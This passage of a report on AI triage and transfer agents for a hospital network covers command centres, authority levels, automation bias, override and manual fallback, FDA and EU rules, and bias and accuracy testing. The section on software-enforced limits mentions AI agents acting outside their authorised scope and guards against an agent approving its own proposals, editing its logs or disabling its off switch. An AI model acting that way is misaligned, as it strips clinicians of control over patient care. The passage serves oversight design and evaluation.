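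A transfer rate measures how often patients move between hospitals, but not whether they lived longer, saw a doctor sooner, reached a more suitable hospital or needed to move at all. The study also did not compare states with and without centres, so other changes during the pandemic may explain part of the rise. Richert and colleagues suggest that the centres may have cleared a backlog of transfers, which would fit the later decline.

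The patients who were transferred may not have been those with the most to gain. When the centres opened, transfers of the least urgent group rose by 46%. Transfers of critical patients rose by an estimated 14%, but the data were also compatible with a 12% fall.

Hospitals like C are the hardest to help. Sarzynski and colleagues examined transfers out of 681 US hospitals and found that fewer patients than usual moved during the busiest weeks of the pandemic. Small urban hospitals under heavy strain increased their transfers, by 48% at peak, but the 18 small rural hospitals under heavy strain did not raise theirs above the earlier level in any wave.

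Better software would remove only some of the obstacles. Seven of the eight state centres relied on bed data that people entered by hand, and an agent with live data could improve on that. In Marr and colleagues' interviews, one hospital reported that the time needed to connect the two doctors for a transfer fell from four or five hours to six minutes once a dedicated doctor handled the calls. But an agent can't create ambulances or staffed beds, and none of the eight centres could make a hospital accept a patient.

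### Command centres' claims

A command centre is a control room where staff monitor beds, queues and transport for a hospital or a network and act on what they find. Some centres also use forecasts from AI models. Varghese (2026) reports in *The CARE Framework* that 68 of 6,093 US hospitals have a fully operational AI command centre.

The centres report improvements in patient flow. AdventHealth in Florida reported that admitted emergency patients got a bed more than 23 minutes sooner, according to the American Hospital Association article *How Hospital Command Centers Streamline Patient Flow*. At Sutter Health's three pilot hospitals in California, emergency visits became 8% shorter in 2025, while transfers and direct admissions rose by 29%. The article describes no comparison hospitals for either system. Varghese reports that AdventHealth's transfers between its own hospitals rose by more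 than 600% during the pandemic, but warns against reading such case studies as proof of cause and effect.

Bradford, in northern England, is one of the few places where the claims can be checked. GE HealthCare, which supplied the technology, reports in its case study *Bradford Teaching Hospitals NHS FT Command Centre* that the hospital trust rose from 119th to fifth out of 140 on the national emergency care standard. Varghese cites a 90% fall in the number of patients placed in the wrong beds.

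The independent evaluation was much less favourable. *Effect of a hospital command centre on patient safety* found that the centre may have made care safer, but deaths also fell at the comparison hospital. The researchers found no significant change in their safety measures when they looked separately at the introduction of the screens and software. Their related work also found no improvement in patient flow.

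Both accounts could be accurate. A hospital can climb a ranking because others get worse, and the evaluation's data ended in August 2021, so it would have missed later gains. But only the evaluation had a comparison hospital, so its results deserve more weight. They are indirect evidence about an agent that chooses between hospitals, since Bradford's centre mostly managed patients within one hospital. A favourable 2023 review, *Can we improve healthcare with centralized management systems*, still describes the research on command centres as sparse.

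### One central agent or one for each hospital

Separate agents could make the wrong choice for the man with the gallbladder infection. An agent that minimises harm only to C's patients would send him to A, because that harm is 0.023 if he goes and 0.036 if he stays. A's agent would refuse him, because he adds 0.018 to the harm its own patients face. The outcome would depend on which hospital made the decision. A central agent would add up the effects on all patients and keep him at C.

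Separate agents could reach the same answer if A's agent told C's agent how much harm accepting the man would do to A's patients. If it reported 0.018, C's agent would compare that with his gain of 0.013 and keep him. If A were quieter and its agent reported 0.009, C's agent would transfer him. This arrangement needs little shared data, but it works only if the reports are honest, because a hospital that didn't want him could report 0.030 even on a quiet night.

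Zhang, Hadfi and Ito (2026), in *Physics-Informed Multi-Agent Coordination for Hospital Patient Flow Optimization*, argue for separate agents in the departments of a single hospital. They say that departments have different aims and see different information, and that a single score for the whole hospital would neglect some departments' aims. A central controller would also have to collect detailed data from every department. These arguments are stronger for hospitals with different owners.

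Zhang and colleagues warn that agents that learn separately, without communicating, can push bottlenecks back and forth between departments. In their design, each agent therefore sends its neighbours a short summary of its recent behaviour. They report that this design produced shorter delays in simulations than simple dispatch rules or agents that did not communicate. The simulations covered only departments within one hospital, so they do not show whether the method would work between hospitals an hour apart.

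A central agent is probably the better choice for transfers among three hospitals with one owner and one record system. It can count each bed once and compare harm across all three queues, and the calculation is small. Each hospital should still run its own queue, because C's patients need triage even when the connection to A is down. Hospitals with different owners might accept only separate agents with an agreed way of reserving beds. Nobody has compared the two arrangements in a real emergency network.

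### Hospitals that hold back beds or refuse patients

Hospitals still have their own interests under either arrangement. Marr and colleagues found that academic centres send patients out partly to keep beds for complex cases, which also bring in more revenue. Their partners gain from more patients but often avoid those likely to stay long. One network had a rule against sending partners patients who were only waiting for a place in aftercare.

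A hospital may hide free beds partly for financial reasons. Suppose an insurer pays Hospital B a fixed $12,000 for an admission, and each day costs B $2,000. B makes $4,000 on a four-day stay but loses $8,000 on a ten-day stay. If B's managers control what its agent reports, they can avoid the patient who needs ten days by having the agent report no free beds.

Under EMTALA, a hospital with specialised facilities, such as a burns unit, must accept an appropriate transfer of a patient who needs them if it has the capacity. This gives a hospital that doesn't want the patient a reason to understate its capacity, although federal rules also consider whether it has made room for extra patients before.

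A hospital sometimes has a good reason to hold back a bed. If hospital B usually admits two emergency patients between midnight and morning, it can keep two beds free in the evening for those patients. The agent should take bed counts directly from the record system and list each reserved bed with a reason and an expiry time. The network could also publish each hospital's refusals by type of patient, and pay for long stays from a common fund. A manager could still evade these measures by declaring a bed closed for lack of staff.

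Patients can be worse off even when hospitals agree on a transfer. Several interviewees were concerned about who gets moved, and one said their centre mostly sent away people with sickle cell disease, chronic pain or alcohol withdrawal. An agent trained on past transfers would learn to select the same people. One of the 12 centres already uses an AI model to screen emergency patients for transfer, though it is unclear from the interviews whom it selects. The network should compare transfer rates among patients with similar clinical needs, and check whether hospitals move some groups more often for the hospital's convenience than for the patients' care.

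### Patients sent back and forth

Separate agents can also make decisions that are sensible individually but together overload a hospital. Suppose A and C are both crowded, and their agents find the same ten free places at B. Each sends ten patients, which puts B ten over its limit, so B's agent looks for somewhere to send the extra patients. By then A and C have room, and some patients travel twice and end up where they began. Even a central agent could cause this if it used old counts and ignored patients already on the way.

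Several rules would reduce the problem. The agent should count a patient as occupying a place at B as soon as it books the transfer. Parker and colleagues' model can require a minimum number of days between sending patients out of a hospital and taking others in. Zhang and colleagues let a department admit 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of incoming patients, because only opening or closing it would make the flow swing more sharply.

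The agent should leave patients where they are unless the expected gain from moving them clearly exceeds the error in its estimates. Otherwise, a small change in those estimates could reverse a decision it made ten minutes earlier.

A network could ban second transfers made for lack of space, but it must allow others. A patient who moves from A to B with a mild infection may go into shock and need A's intensive care unit. Most of the programmes Marr and colleagues studied track patients who come back, and one reviews every case each week. Such reviews can show whether a patient came back because of unavoidable deterioration or because they were a poor choice for transfer.

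### One fault at every hospital

Three hospitals that rely on one agent are also all affected by its faults. Suppose an update makes the agent treat missing oxygen readings as normal, causing it to miss one dangerously ill patient in every 200 visits. Across the network's 548 visits a day, it would miss nearly three a day. If only Hospital C, which has 55 visits a day, had the faulty version, the agent would miss about two a week.

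Evidence of the shared fault would also accumulate sooner. If staff needed to see ten patients harmed before they recognised the pattern, that would take four days across the network, but five weeks at C alone.

The loss of a working alternative makes the shared fault worse. If three independent agents each failed on 1% of days, all three would fail together about one day in a million. A single shared agent with the same failure rate would fail at all three hospitals on one day in 100. Staff at C could not then send patients to a neighbour with a working system, or compare their results with those of an unaffected hospital, which might reveal the fault.

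Transfers also mean that a fault at one hospital can affect others. If the bed feed from hospital A freezes while showing ten free beds, the agent may keep sending patients there from both B and C until someone calls to ask why.

Buying agents from three suppliers would help less than it would if the agents' errors were independent. The agents might all depend on the same patient record or bed feed, and different models can make similar mistakes, as the language models in Srirag and colleagues' tests did.

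A more practical protection is to update the agent at one hospital at a time. The other two hospitals can then serve as a comparison, and the network still has a working version if the updated one needs repair. The agent should also stop proposing transfers when a bed feed has not changed for an implausibly long time. Each hospital needs a local way to order its queue and staff who can still arrange a transfer by telephone.

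## Deciding what the agent may do without a clinician

Staff at each hospital can go back to their own queue and telephones if the shared agent fails, but they can't check everything it does while it is running. The network therefore has to decide which actions need a clinician's approval. Nobody appears to have tested such a division with an agent that triages emergency patients, so this section relies on regulators' guidance, lawyers' interpretations of it and worked examples with invented figures.

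### Three levels of authority

An agent with the least authority suggests an action and waits for a clinician to agree. With more authority, it announces an action and carries it out unless someone stops it within a set time. With the most authority, it acts at once, and staff can only reverse the action afterwards. The same agent can have different levels of authority for different actions.

| Action | Harm if the agent is wrong | Time left to reverse it | Authority |
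|---|---|---|---|
| Raise urgency | Other patients wait longer | Until a doctor sees the patient | Act alone |
| Lower urgency | A sick patient waits longer, with fewer checks | Unknown, because nobody may notice | Suggest |
| Reorder the queue | Some patients wait longer | Until the next doctor is free | Act unless stopped |
| Hold a bed | The bed stays empty while someone else needs it | Until the hold expires | Act alone, within a limit |
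| Request a transfer | The patient may make a needless journey | Until the ambulance leaves | Act unless stopped, but a doctor approves departure |
| Send a patient home | The patient may get worse with no staff nearby | Almost none | Suggest |

Requiring approval prevents some errors but delays every correct action. Leaving aside the clinician's own time, approval is worth the delay when

e × c × H > (1 − e) × D

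Here e is the share of the agent's proposals that are wrong, c is the share of those errors a clinician would catch, H is the harm from a wrong action, and D is the harm from delaying a correct one.

Suppose the agent is wrong about 1% of the patients it proposes to send home, and a clinician would catch 70% of those errors. If one in five patients wrongly sent home suffers serious harm, H is 200 points on the network's scale, and requiring approval prevents an average of 1.4 points of harm per proposal. Keeping a healthy patient for another 15 minutes might do only 0.1 points of harm, so the agent should ask first.

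The answer is the opposite for calling the resuscitation team, an extreme case of raising urgency. Suppose 20% of the agent's calls are false alarms, a clinician would catch 90% of them, and each false alarm causes 5 points of harm by taking the team away from other patients. Requiring approval then prevents an average of 0.9 points of harm per call. But if approval takes two minutes, and that delay adds ten percentage points to the chance of serious harm for a patient who has stopped breathing, it causes an average of 80 points of harm per call, so the agent should call the team without waiting for approval.

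The network can let the agent hold beds because it can limit the damage in advance. If the agent may hold at most two beds at Hospital A, and each hold expires after an hour unless a nurse renews it, a fault can keep at most two beds empty for an hour. A transfer request is easy to cancel only until the ambulance leaves, so a doctor should approve the departure even when EMTALA does not require a certificate. Under EMTALA, an agent in the US also cannot send people home on its own, because assigning a triage level does not count as the examination the law requires.

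The middle level of authority works only if someone sees the announcement in time. Suppose the nurse in charge looks at the agent's screen once every ten minutes on average, at irregular moments. She has an 18% chance of seeing an announcement within two minutes and an 86% chance within 20 minutes. With a two-minute window, the agent would in effect be acting alone about four times out of five. The network should therefore measure how often staff look at the screen before it sets the window. If an action can't wait long enough for staff to see the announcement, the network must either page someone or let the agent act alone.

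### Raising urgency but never lowering it

A rule that lets the agent raise a patient's urgency but never lower it restricts what the agent writes in the record much more than it restricts the order in which patients are seen. Raising some patients' urgency out of caution can make others wait longer. Suppose six patients at level 3 are waiting for one doctor at Hospital B, and the agent raises five of them to level 2. The sixth stays at level 3 but now waits behind the other five, just as if the agent had lowered that patient to level 4 and left the rest alone.

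The harm from a false upgrade depends on whom the patient overtakes:

harm = patients overtaken × treatment minutes × harm per patient per minute

A false upgrade might lead to a 15-minute consultation that delays four other people. If they are as sensitive to delay as the man with the suspected gallbladder infection, each loses 0.2 points a minute, and together they lose 12 points. If they have minor injuries and each loses 0.001 points a minute, the total is 0.06 points.

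In the earlier threshold calculation, missing a critically ill patient carried a penalty of 200 points, so about 17 false upgrades at 12 points each would cancel the benefit of one correct upgrade. At the lower of the two thresholds, the agent would make 26 false upgrades for every critically ill patient it found. In a queue full of people like the man with the gallbladder infection, its upgrades would do more harm than good. At the higher threshold, with about 12 false upgrades for each critically ill patient found, they would still help overall.

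A better argument for the rule is that staff notice a wrongly raised priority sooner than a wrongly lowered one. A doctor soon sees a patient whose priority the agent wrongly raised, and can correct the mistake then. A patient whose priority it wrongly lowered gets fewer checks, so the mistake can go unnoticed. The harm from this second mistake also falls mostly on one very sick person.

On balance, the agent should raise a patient's urgency level on its own but only suggest lowering it. If more than a set number of the upgrades it has made within an hour are still unchecked by a nurse, it should page a senior nurse. It should also keep upgrading, because a patient's level must not depend on how many other patients the agent has already upgraded.

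The agent also needs a way to undo upgrades based on bad data. If it raised a patient's priority because someone typed an oxygen saturation of 9% instead of 99%, it could restore the last level a nurse assigned once the figure is corrected, unless a nurse objects.

Moving an upgraded patient ahead of others is a separate action in the table. The nurse who makes the brief check proposed earlier can stop the move any time before the next doctor is free. If nobody has checked by then, the patient moves ahead.

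### Why clinicians miss the agent's errors

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on an automated system's suggestions. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, describes two forms of it in its guidance *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026). People may follow wrong advice or fail to act because no advice appeared.

Either could have harmed the woman with abdominal pain at Hospital C. A nurse might have accepted a suggested level 3 despite the patient's pulse of 120. Or the patient might have sat in the waiting room without triggering an alert, and staff might have assumed she was stable because there was none. The second error is a particular danger with an agent that is good at raising urgency, because staff may gradually stop looking for patients it has missed.

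The FDA argues that automation bias gets worse in urgent situations because people have too little time to consider other information. It cites only a 2004 aerospace conference paper on time-critical decision support. In *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice*, the law firm Cooley objects that the 2004 paper predates the widespread use of smartphones, and that physicians make urgent decisions all the time. The 2004 paper's age doesn't make it wrong, but the paper can't show how often nurses would accept a wrong triage level from a current AI system.

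A tool can cause this kind of error even if it improves triage on average, as the one in the evaluation Xi summarised did. Suppose nurses working alone find 80% of critically ill patients. A tool gives the right advice for 90% of those patients, and nurses then find 95% of them. When the advice is wrong, they find only 40%. Overall they find 89.5%, but they find only half as many of the patients the tool gets wrong as they would have found without it. To measure this effect, researchers would have to randomly assign nurses to receive correct or deliberately wrong advice on the same written cases.

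Large numbers of alerts make careful review even harder. At the lower threshold, the agent would flag about 141 patients a day across the three hospitals, of whom five would be critically ill. Hospital C, which has a tenth of the visits, would have 14 flags a day, and one flagged patient every two days would be critically ill. A nurse there who dismissed every flag would be right 26 times out of 27, and would come to believe from experience that dismissing them was safe.

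A senior nurse who has to confirm the agent's urgent ratings may have no time to do anything else. In Gupta and colleagues' simulated clinic, she would have had to confirm one every 106 seconds. If a proper check takes three minutes, that is full-time work for 1.7 nurses. A hospital that gave the job to one nurse would have a record of her approvals, but she could not have spent three minutes on each.

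One remedy is to have the nurse record her own triage level before she sees the agent's. This takes longer, so the network could reserve it for when a second opinion matters most: when the agent proposes lowering a level or sending someone home, and when a patient's estimated risk might lie on either side of the threshold.

### An override that works on a busy shift

A nurse can judge whether to overrule the agent only if she can quickly see why it acted. The FDA recommends that decision-support software show the relevant facts about the patient, point out missing or unexpected data, and put the most important information first. For the woman at C, the screen might read "Level 2: pulse 120, blood pressure 92/50, no pregnancy test recorded" rather than list 972 variables, which would be useless at the front desk.

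Any triage nurse should be able to change a patient's level in one step and give the reason afterwards. If the software requires a written explanation first, busy staff will accept decisions they disagree with.

The override also has to undo everything that followed from the original decision. If a doctor at C decides to operate there after all, cancelling the transfer should release the bed at A and free the ambulance. Otherwise A would keep a bed empty for a patient who isn't coming.

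An agent that rechecks the queue every five minutes could undo a nurse's decision 12 times an hour. After a nurse lowers a patient's level, the agent should raise it again only when it has new information, such as a fresh blood pressure reading, and should show her what changed. It should never lower a level that a nurse has raised.

Overrides that affect another hospital need a limit. A nurse at C may keep her own patient there, but she shouldn't be able to claim the last bed at A if A's staff object. The transfer centre should settle that dispute, with a doctor from each hospital on the call.

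### Going back to manual triage

The nurse in charge at each hospital should be able to switch the agent off there without asking anyone. The screens must then show plainly that it is off, because staff could mistake a list that has stopped updating for a lack of new patients. The screens should show the same thing if a fault stops the agent.

Staff will need a recent copy of the queue on a computer that doesn't depend on the agent, and a printed copy in case the computers are down too. Both should list each patient's arrival time, latest vital signs, current triage level and the last level a nurse assigned. Nurses can then apply the ESI and strict acuity order by hand, since they can't easily recalculate harm per minute for 30 people.

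With 30 patients waiting at Hospital B and three minutes for each check, three nurses would need half an hour to recheck everyone. They should start with patients at level 2 and those no nurse has assessed, then move to those with the oldest readings. Meanwhile, someone at the transfer centre has to phone about every ambulance on the road and every bed the agent was holding.

When the agent comes back online, staff must first enter the patients who arrived while it was off. It should then only make suggestions until a nurse confirms that its queue matches the patients in the waiting room.

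All of this assumes that nurses can still triage. If they assessed only the 10% of patients whom the agent declined to rate, a nurse at Hospital C might assess one or two per shift. Each hospital in the network could run one shift in 20 without the agent, which would give nurses about 10,000 visits a year for practice and test the fallback before an emergency.

### Limits that the software enforces

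In its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), OpenAI described AI agents that acted outside their authorised scope in tests that year. A hospital network therefore can't rely on instructions alone to keep a triage agent within its authority. The record system should block any action that the agent's account isn't permitted to take.

Under the table above, the account could raise a level and draft a transfer certificate, but it could not discharge a patient or sign the certificate. The agent should have no access to clinicians' passwords, since with them it could approve its own proposals. It shouldn't be able to change the weights in its objective, edit the log of its actions or disable the off switch. Separate accounts for each hospital would let staff at C cut off the agent there while it continues to work at A and B.

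These limits can't prevent harm from actions the agent is allowed to take. An agent that may raise a patient's urgency could still raise every patient's, so the network also needs the limit on unchecked upgrades.

### US law on urgent decisions

Since the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, US law has excluded some decision-support software from the definition of a medical device. The software must meet four criteria:

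1. It does not analyse medical images, signals from diagnostic tests or patterns from monitoring equipment.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information.
3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional.
4. It lets that professional review the basis for a recommendation independently, so that they do not rely mainly on the software.

The FDA's nonbinding guidance on these criteria, dated 29 January 2026, replaced a version issued on 6 January. The FDA reads the third criterion to mean that software must not replace or direct a clinician's judgment, so an agent that assigns triage levels and moves patients by itself would fail it. Repeated monitoring would also cause a problem under the first criterion. Routine vital signs from a single visit generally don't count as a pattern, but the FDA's examples of devices include software that analyses hourly oxygen and heart-rate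 readings to warn of deterioration.

It is harder to say whether a tool that only suggests a triage level is also a device. The FDA writes that software for "a critical, time-sensitive task or decision" cannot meet the fourth criterion, because the clinician is unlikely to have time to review the reasoning. A later passage in the same guidance is less strict. It treats the "time-critical" nature of a decision, a term the guidance never defines, as something the FDA considers along with the level of automation.

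Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) explains that in January the FDA moved the limit on time-critical use from the third criterion to the fourth and kept its overall approach the same. The guidance's text supports this reading. JD Supra's *“Deregulation” on the Menu* instead describes the FDA as having removed its discussion of automation and urgency, which would leave more software unregulated.

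The move was incomplete, however. National Law Review's *Ringing in the New Year with Digital Health* (2026) pointed out that the 6 January version still applied the time limit to the third criterion in at least one place. The FDA deleted such wording on 29 January but left several examples in which urgent software fails "Criterion 3 or 4".

Those examples are the best guide to where triage falls. Software that estimates the risk of death 90 days after a lung transplant can fall outside device rules, but a tool that predicts a heart attack or similar event within the next 24 hours can't. The FDA would let software recommend a single course of care for chronic back pain without regulating it as a device, but not for acute back pain after an injury, where the patient may need immediate treatment. Software also counts as a device if it uses a radiologist's findings and other patient information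 to indicate whether someone should go to a major stroke centre, a task close to choosing a hospital within a network.

A supplier should therefore expect a triage tool for emergency patients to count as a medical device, even if the tool only makes suggestions. A supplier that believes otherwise should ask the FDA. The supplier may need FDA clearance or approval before selling the device, and separate rules cover later updates.

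### High-risk status in the European Union

The EU's AI Act lists emergency patient triage among its high-risk uses, in point 5(d) of Annex III. In its *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (May 2026), the European Commission gives the example of a high-risk system that prioritises patients in an emergency department without making any clinical assessment or diagnosis. The Act permits such systems but imposes duties, which the law firm Taylor Wessing says include risk management, data governance, logging and human oversight.

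Limiting the agent to suggestions doesn't change its EU risk classification. Osborne Clarke's *EU draft guidelines sharpen high-risk AI classification for medtech and digital health* (2026) explains that high-risk systems must have human oversight, and that having it doesn't remove them from the category. The European Commission classes software as high-risk if it flags life-threatening emergency calls, even when a human call-taker makes the decision.

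According to the Commission, point 5(d) does not cover software that estimates healing times for bed management or schedules appointments. But Osborne Clarke notes that regulators may treat several connected AI systems as one, in which case a single high-risk part makes the whole system high-risk. An agent that both triages patients and manages beds would probably be high-risk as a whole.

A triage system can count as high-risk under the EU AI Act in two ways, which apply from different dates. The first is to be a medical device that needs an independent assessor's approval. That means roughly Class IIa and above in the EU's device classes, according to the lawyer Nils Lölfing, quoted in *EU Commission drafts guidelines on classifying high-risk systems under the AI Act* (Eglovitch, 2026). The second is to have a use listed in Annex III of the Act.

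The date for Annex III systems was originally 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed it to 2 December 2027, National Law Review reports. For systems that are high-risk because they are regulated products, including medical devices, the date is now 2 August 2028, according to a summary by Latvia's central bank, Latvijas Banka.

It is unclear which date applies to a triage agent that is also a medical device. Osborne Clarke reads the draft as applying both routes at once, so the first duties would start in December 2027. The European Commission writes that Annex III applies if the device route does not, which suggests that such an agent would have until August 2028. A network that prepares for December 2027 will be ready under either reading.

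The Commission took comments on its draft until 23 July 2026. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act* points out that even a final version would not bind the courts, and that only the EU's Court of Justice can give a binding interpretation. Device makers' duties may also change, as Taylor Wessing describes a December 2025 proposal under which the device rules would take over most of the AI Act's role for medical devices.

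Osborne Clarke warns that an organisation may also take on a developer's duties when it changes the purpose of an AI tool it has bought. This might apply to a hospital network that bought a tool to advise nurses and then let it reorder the queue by itself. Before giving any agent more authority, the network should ask the supplier whether the approved use covers the change. It should also require a new safety case, which is a written argument, with evidence, that the agent is acceptably safe for the new use.

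## Testing the agent before it affects patients

A network can gather much of the evidence for a safety case while nurses still make every triage decision. It can test the agent on past records, on written cases, in a simulated network of hospitals, and finally in silent mode, where the agent works on live data but staff never see its output. The evidence on past records and written cases comes from tests of language models, some of them tools for patients at home. Researchers have described simulated hospitals, but these measure clinical work rather than beds and queues. The silent-mode figures are calculations for the example network.

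### Past records

To test an agent on past records, researchers give it what the nurse knew at triage and compare its answer with a standard. Almost every record contains the level the nurse assigned, but that level is a flawed standard because nurses make the errors the agent is supposed to avoid. At the Kaiser rates, nurses in the example network place about 2,000 critically ill patients a year at level 3 or below. An agent that copied every nurse would score 100% and miss the same 2,000 patients. If another agent correctly moved 500 of them up to level 2, the test would count those changes as overtriage.

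Nurses also make more triage errors with some groups of patients than with others. HealthDay's *Over-, Undertriage in ED Common for Children With Behavioral Health Symptoms* (2026) summarises a study of 15 US emergency departments, in which staff assigned the appropriate level in only 34.4% of children's behavioural health visits. After adjustment for other factors, the odds of undertriage were 46% higher for Hispanic children and 28% higher for Black children than for White children, and 31% higher for children whose families preferred Spanish rather than English. If an agent were tested against the levels nurses assigned, it would score better by reproducing these disparities.

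A second opinion on triage levels helps only a little. In their study of Korean triage conversations, Lee and colleagues compared the levels nurses and physicians assigned in 50 randomly chosen cases and found high agreement, but two groups with the same training can make the same mistakes.

The alternative, judging the agent by what later happened to each patient, also has problems. *Beyond Acuity Accuracy* (Heerschap, Foote and colleagues, 2026) considered using hospital admission, intensive care and death, but decided against making them the main standard. A patient with life-threatening symptoms may avoid intensive care because staff treated them quickly, and admission depends partly on local habits. If only intensive care and death counted, a patient whose throat was closing and who recovered after an injection of adrenaline would look like one who could have waited.

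A better outcome measure for triage would include urgent treatments as well as deaths. The network could count a patient as critically ill if, within a few hours of arrival, they died or received help with breathing, a transfusion, emergency surgery or a clot-dissolving drug. This measure still depends on what staff noticed, because a patient whose stroke nobody recognised would not have received the drug. Senior clinicians should therefore review a random sample of visits, along with those where the agent and the nurse differed by two or more triage levels, without seeing the level either assigned.

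The agent must see only what was in the record at the time of triage. Heerschap and colleagues built their cases from physicians' histories, which they warn may include conclusions reached after the first assessment. An agent given the note "abdominal pain, concern for ruptured ectopic" doesn't have to recognize the possible emergency itself.

Past records also make it easy to test how the agent handles bad data. For example, testers can delete the oxygen reading from 10,000 records and count how many triage levels change. Lee, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *From Promising Capabilities to Pervasive Bias*, tested models with missing data and with patients unlike those in the training set, and found that language models handled these conditions better than conventional machine learning.

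### Changing one detail in a pair of patients

Outcomes also allow a sharper test of fairness. In a study published in *npj Digital Medicine* in October 2026, Philip Jarrett and other researchers at UT Southwestern, a medical centre in Dallas, used outcomes to check whether stigmatising details change which patients a model puts first.

UT Southwestern's *Artificial intelligence-enabled triage tools may reflect human biases* (2026) describes a test of three open-source language models on emergency records from Stanford Medicine and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center. The researchers paired patients who had looked about equally ill on arrival, only one of whom later deteriorated. Each model had to choose which patient was more likely to get worse and which should be seen first. With neutral clinical information, all three did well above chance.

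The researchers then added a single detail to the record of the patient who later deteriorated and asked the model again. The two patients had looked similar, so the model couldn't succeed just by picking the one with the higher triage level. The researchers could tell a harmful change in the model's answer from a harmless one because they knew the outcome, and they could attribute the change to the added detail because nothing else was different.

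*Scientists tested AI tools that help ERs decide who goes first* (Alexander, 2026) describes 221,556 comparisons with 18 kinds of added detail. When the added detail was frequent emergency visits, as many as 9.4% of a model's answers switched to the other patient, who did not deteriorate. With a history of psychiatric emergencies, the figure was as high as 9.5%. The frequent-visitor description caused some harmful shifts in every model and at both hospitals. Race, language and insurance status caused no consistent harmful shift.

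Stigmatising wording did more harm than neutral wording in every case, by 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points. Some of that difference may come from facts rather than tone, because one pair compared "opioid use disorder, on maintenance therapy" with "active IV drug use, heroin, last use today", which are different medical situations. A better test would keep the facts the same and compare "17 visits in the past 12 months" with "frequent flyer".

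The label also had no connection with who actually deteriorated, because the researchers had added it. The study therefore shows that such a label can change a model's output, but not whether real frequent visitors have a lower risk. To find that out, the network would have to check the agent's calibration among its own frequent visitors.

The models compared two patients at a time instead of ordering a whole waiting room, and the results differed a lot between models. Jarrett advises testing each tool against real patient outcomes before use. The network would need to repeat the test with its own agent, at all three hospitals, and again after an update. It should first run each unchanged pair several times, because some language models give different answers to the same question. The testers should then count only the changes that exceed this normal variation.

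Another way to build the comparison is to vary the remarks about a patient within the same visit. *Uncovering Latent Bias in LLM-Based Emergency Department Triage Through Proxy Variables* (2026) uses an older model, GPT-4o mini, to assign each visit an ESI level once as it stands, once with a positive remark about the patient and once with a negative one. This method needs no data on patient outcomes, so it can show that a remark changes the level but not which level was right.

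*Artificial Intolerance* (2026) contains instructions for a language model to rewrite notes without language that blames patients, doubts them or maligns their character. A network could run the agent on both versions of the notes. If the agent assigns different triage levels, clinicians should check whether the rewriting removed a prejudice or a relevant fact. Recent drug injection, for example, can point to a dangerous infection.

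### Written cases

Clinicians can write cases for situations that are rare in old records, and can produce many versions of one case that differ in a single respect. The best-known example is *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026), which tested OpenAI's consumer health tool.

The researchers began with 30 clinical scenarios and wrote each one with and without test results and vital signs, which made 60 cases. They presented every case in 16 versions, for a total of 960 interactions. The versions varied four factors: whether the patient was Black or White, whether the patient was a man or a woman, whether the text included a statement that might sway the answer, such as false reassurance, and whether it included an obstacle to getting care. The 16 versions covered every combination, so the researchers could measure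 the effect of each factor while holding the other three fixed. Three physicians had used clinical guidelines to set the correct answers, on a scale from staying at home to going to an emergency department immediately.

The tool undertriaged 52% of the emergencies, a figure that made the news but came from 64 answers about just two illnesses. With worsening asthma, the tool advised waiting too long in 28 of 32 answers. With diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood, it did so in five of 32. The researchers later added stroke, severe allergic reaction, meningitis and a torn aorta, and the tool did not undertriage in any of those 128 answers. Across all six illnesses, the undertriage rate was 17%.

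The 52% and 17% figures depend on which illnesses the researchers chose, so they don't estimate how often the tool would fail in real emergencies. A reviewer of Ramaswamy's paper made this point and added, according to the peer review file, that the model "isn't truly being stress tested 960 times" if most variations don't affect its answer. Sixteen versions of one asthma attack are a good test of the 16 variations, but they test the tool on only one asthma case.

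In borderline cases, where either of two neighbouring answers was acceptable, the swaying statement raised the share of shifted answers from 3.3% to 13.3%. The study found no significant effect of race or gender, but it could easily have missed one. In clear cases that needed care within two days, the tool undertriaged in 19 of 112 answers for Black patients and 16 of 112 for White patients. Those numbers are compatible with odds of undertriage for Black patients from half to more than seven times those for White patients.

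Testing more cases can change how a finding is interpreted, as happened with the tool's suicide alerts. In one scenario, a patient described a method of suicide. The tool showed a crisis message in all 16 versions without test results and in none of the 16 with them, so the test results seemed to switch the message off. When the researchers added five more scenarios, one showed the opposite pattern and most showed no message at all. In a news release from his health system, reported by Becker's Hospital Review, senior researcher Girish Nadkarni said the alerts were "inverted relative to clinical risk". In the full counts, the message appeared in 17% of answers when the patient had identified a method and in 20% when they had not. The alerts were unreliable, but those figures are weak evidence that they were inverted.

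OpenAI told Pulse, a British magazine for doctors, that the study did not reflect how people typically use the tool, which it continues to update. Two reviewers had also doubted that the prompts resembled real ones. Each prompt listed symptoms and history under headings, with instructions to use only that information and to answer with one of four letters. Ramaswamy and colleagues replied that they needed standard wording to isolate each factor, and argued that real, messier messages would probably produce at least as many errors.

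A replication only partly supports that argument. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) describes a test of all 60 cases on six leading models, using four formats that contained the same information. Rewriting the cases in a patient's own words and letting the models answer freely made the results slightly worse. Using the patient's words but requiring a fixed category gave better results than both that format and the original. So the network should test its agent on the kind of notes its nurses write and require the kind of answer it will have to record.

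Measured accuracy also depends on the mix of test cases. Cai and colleagues report 89% accuracy on their urology cases, but half of those cases needed immediate emergency care, so a model that sent everyone to the emergency department would have scored 50%. Tests that use complete written cases also miss a model's tendency to stay fixed on the first complaint, which Srirag and colleagues found by releasing the facts gradually.

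### SAFE-Triage

A tool can write clear, reassuring advice and still get the urgency wrong, so a single accuracy figure is not enough. Heerschap and colleagues' SAFE-Triage, a framework published in November 2026, combines four kinds of evaluation: ratings by people, automatic measurements, ratings by another language model, and simulated cases of rare or dangerous illness. They tried it on two tools meant to advise patients before they reach hospital. One was GPT-5.2 with written instructions. The other used a statistical model to set the ESI level from the patient's age, sex, medical history, main complaint and symptoms, which the tool gathered through yes-or-no questions. A language model then added a few questions, chose advice to match that level, and wrote the suggested diagnoses and a summary for clinicians.

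| | Language model alone | Statistical model with yes-or-no questions |
|---|---|---|
| Same ESI level as the nurse | 57.5% | 42.8% |
| Undertriage | 13.1% | 29.8% |
| Overtriage | 29.5% | 27.4% |
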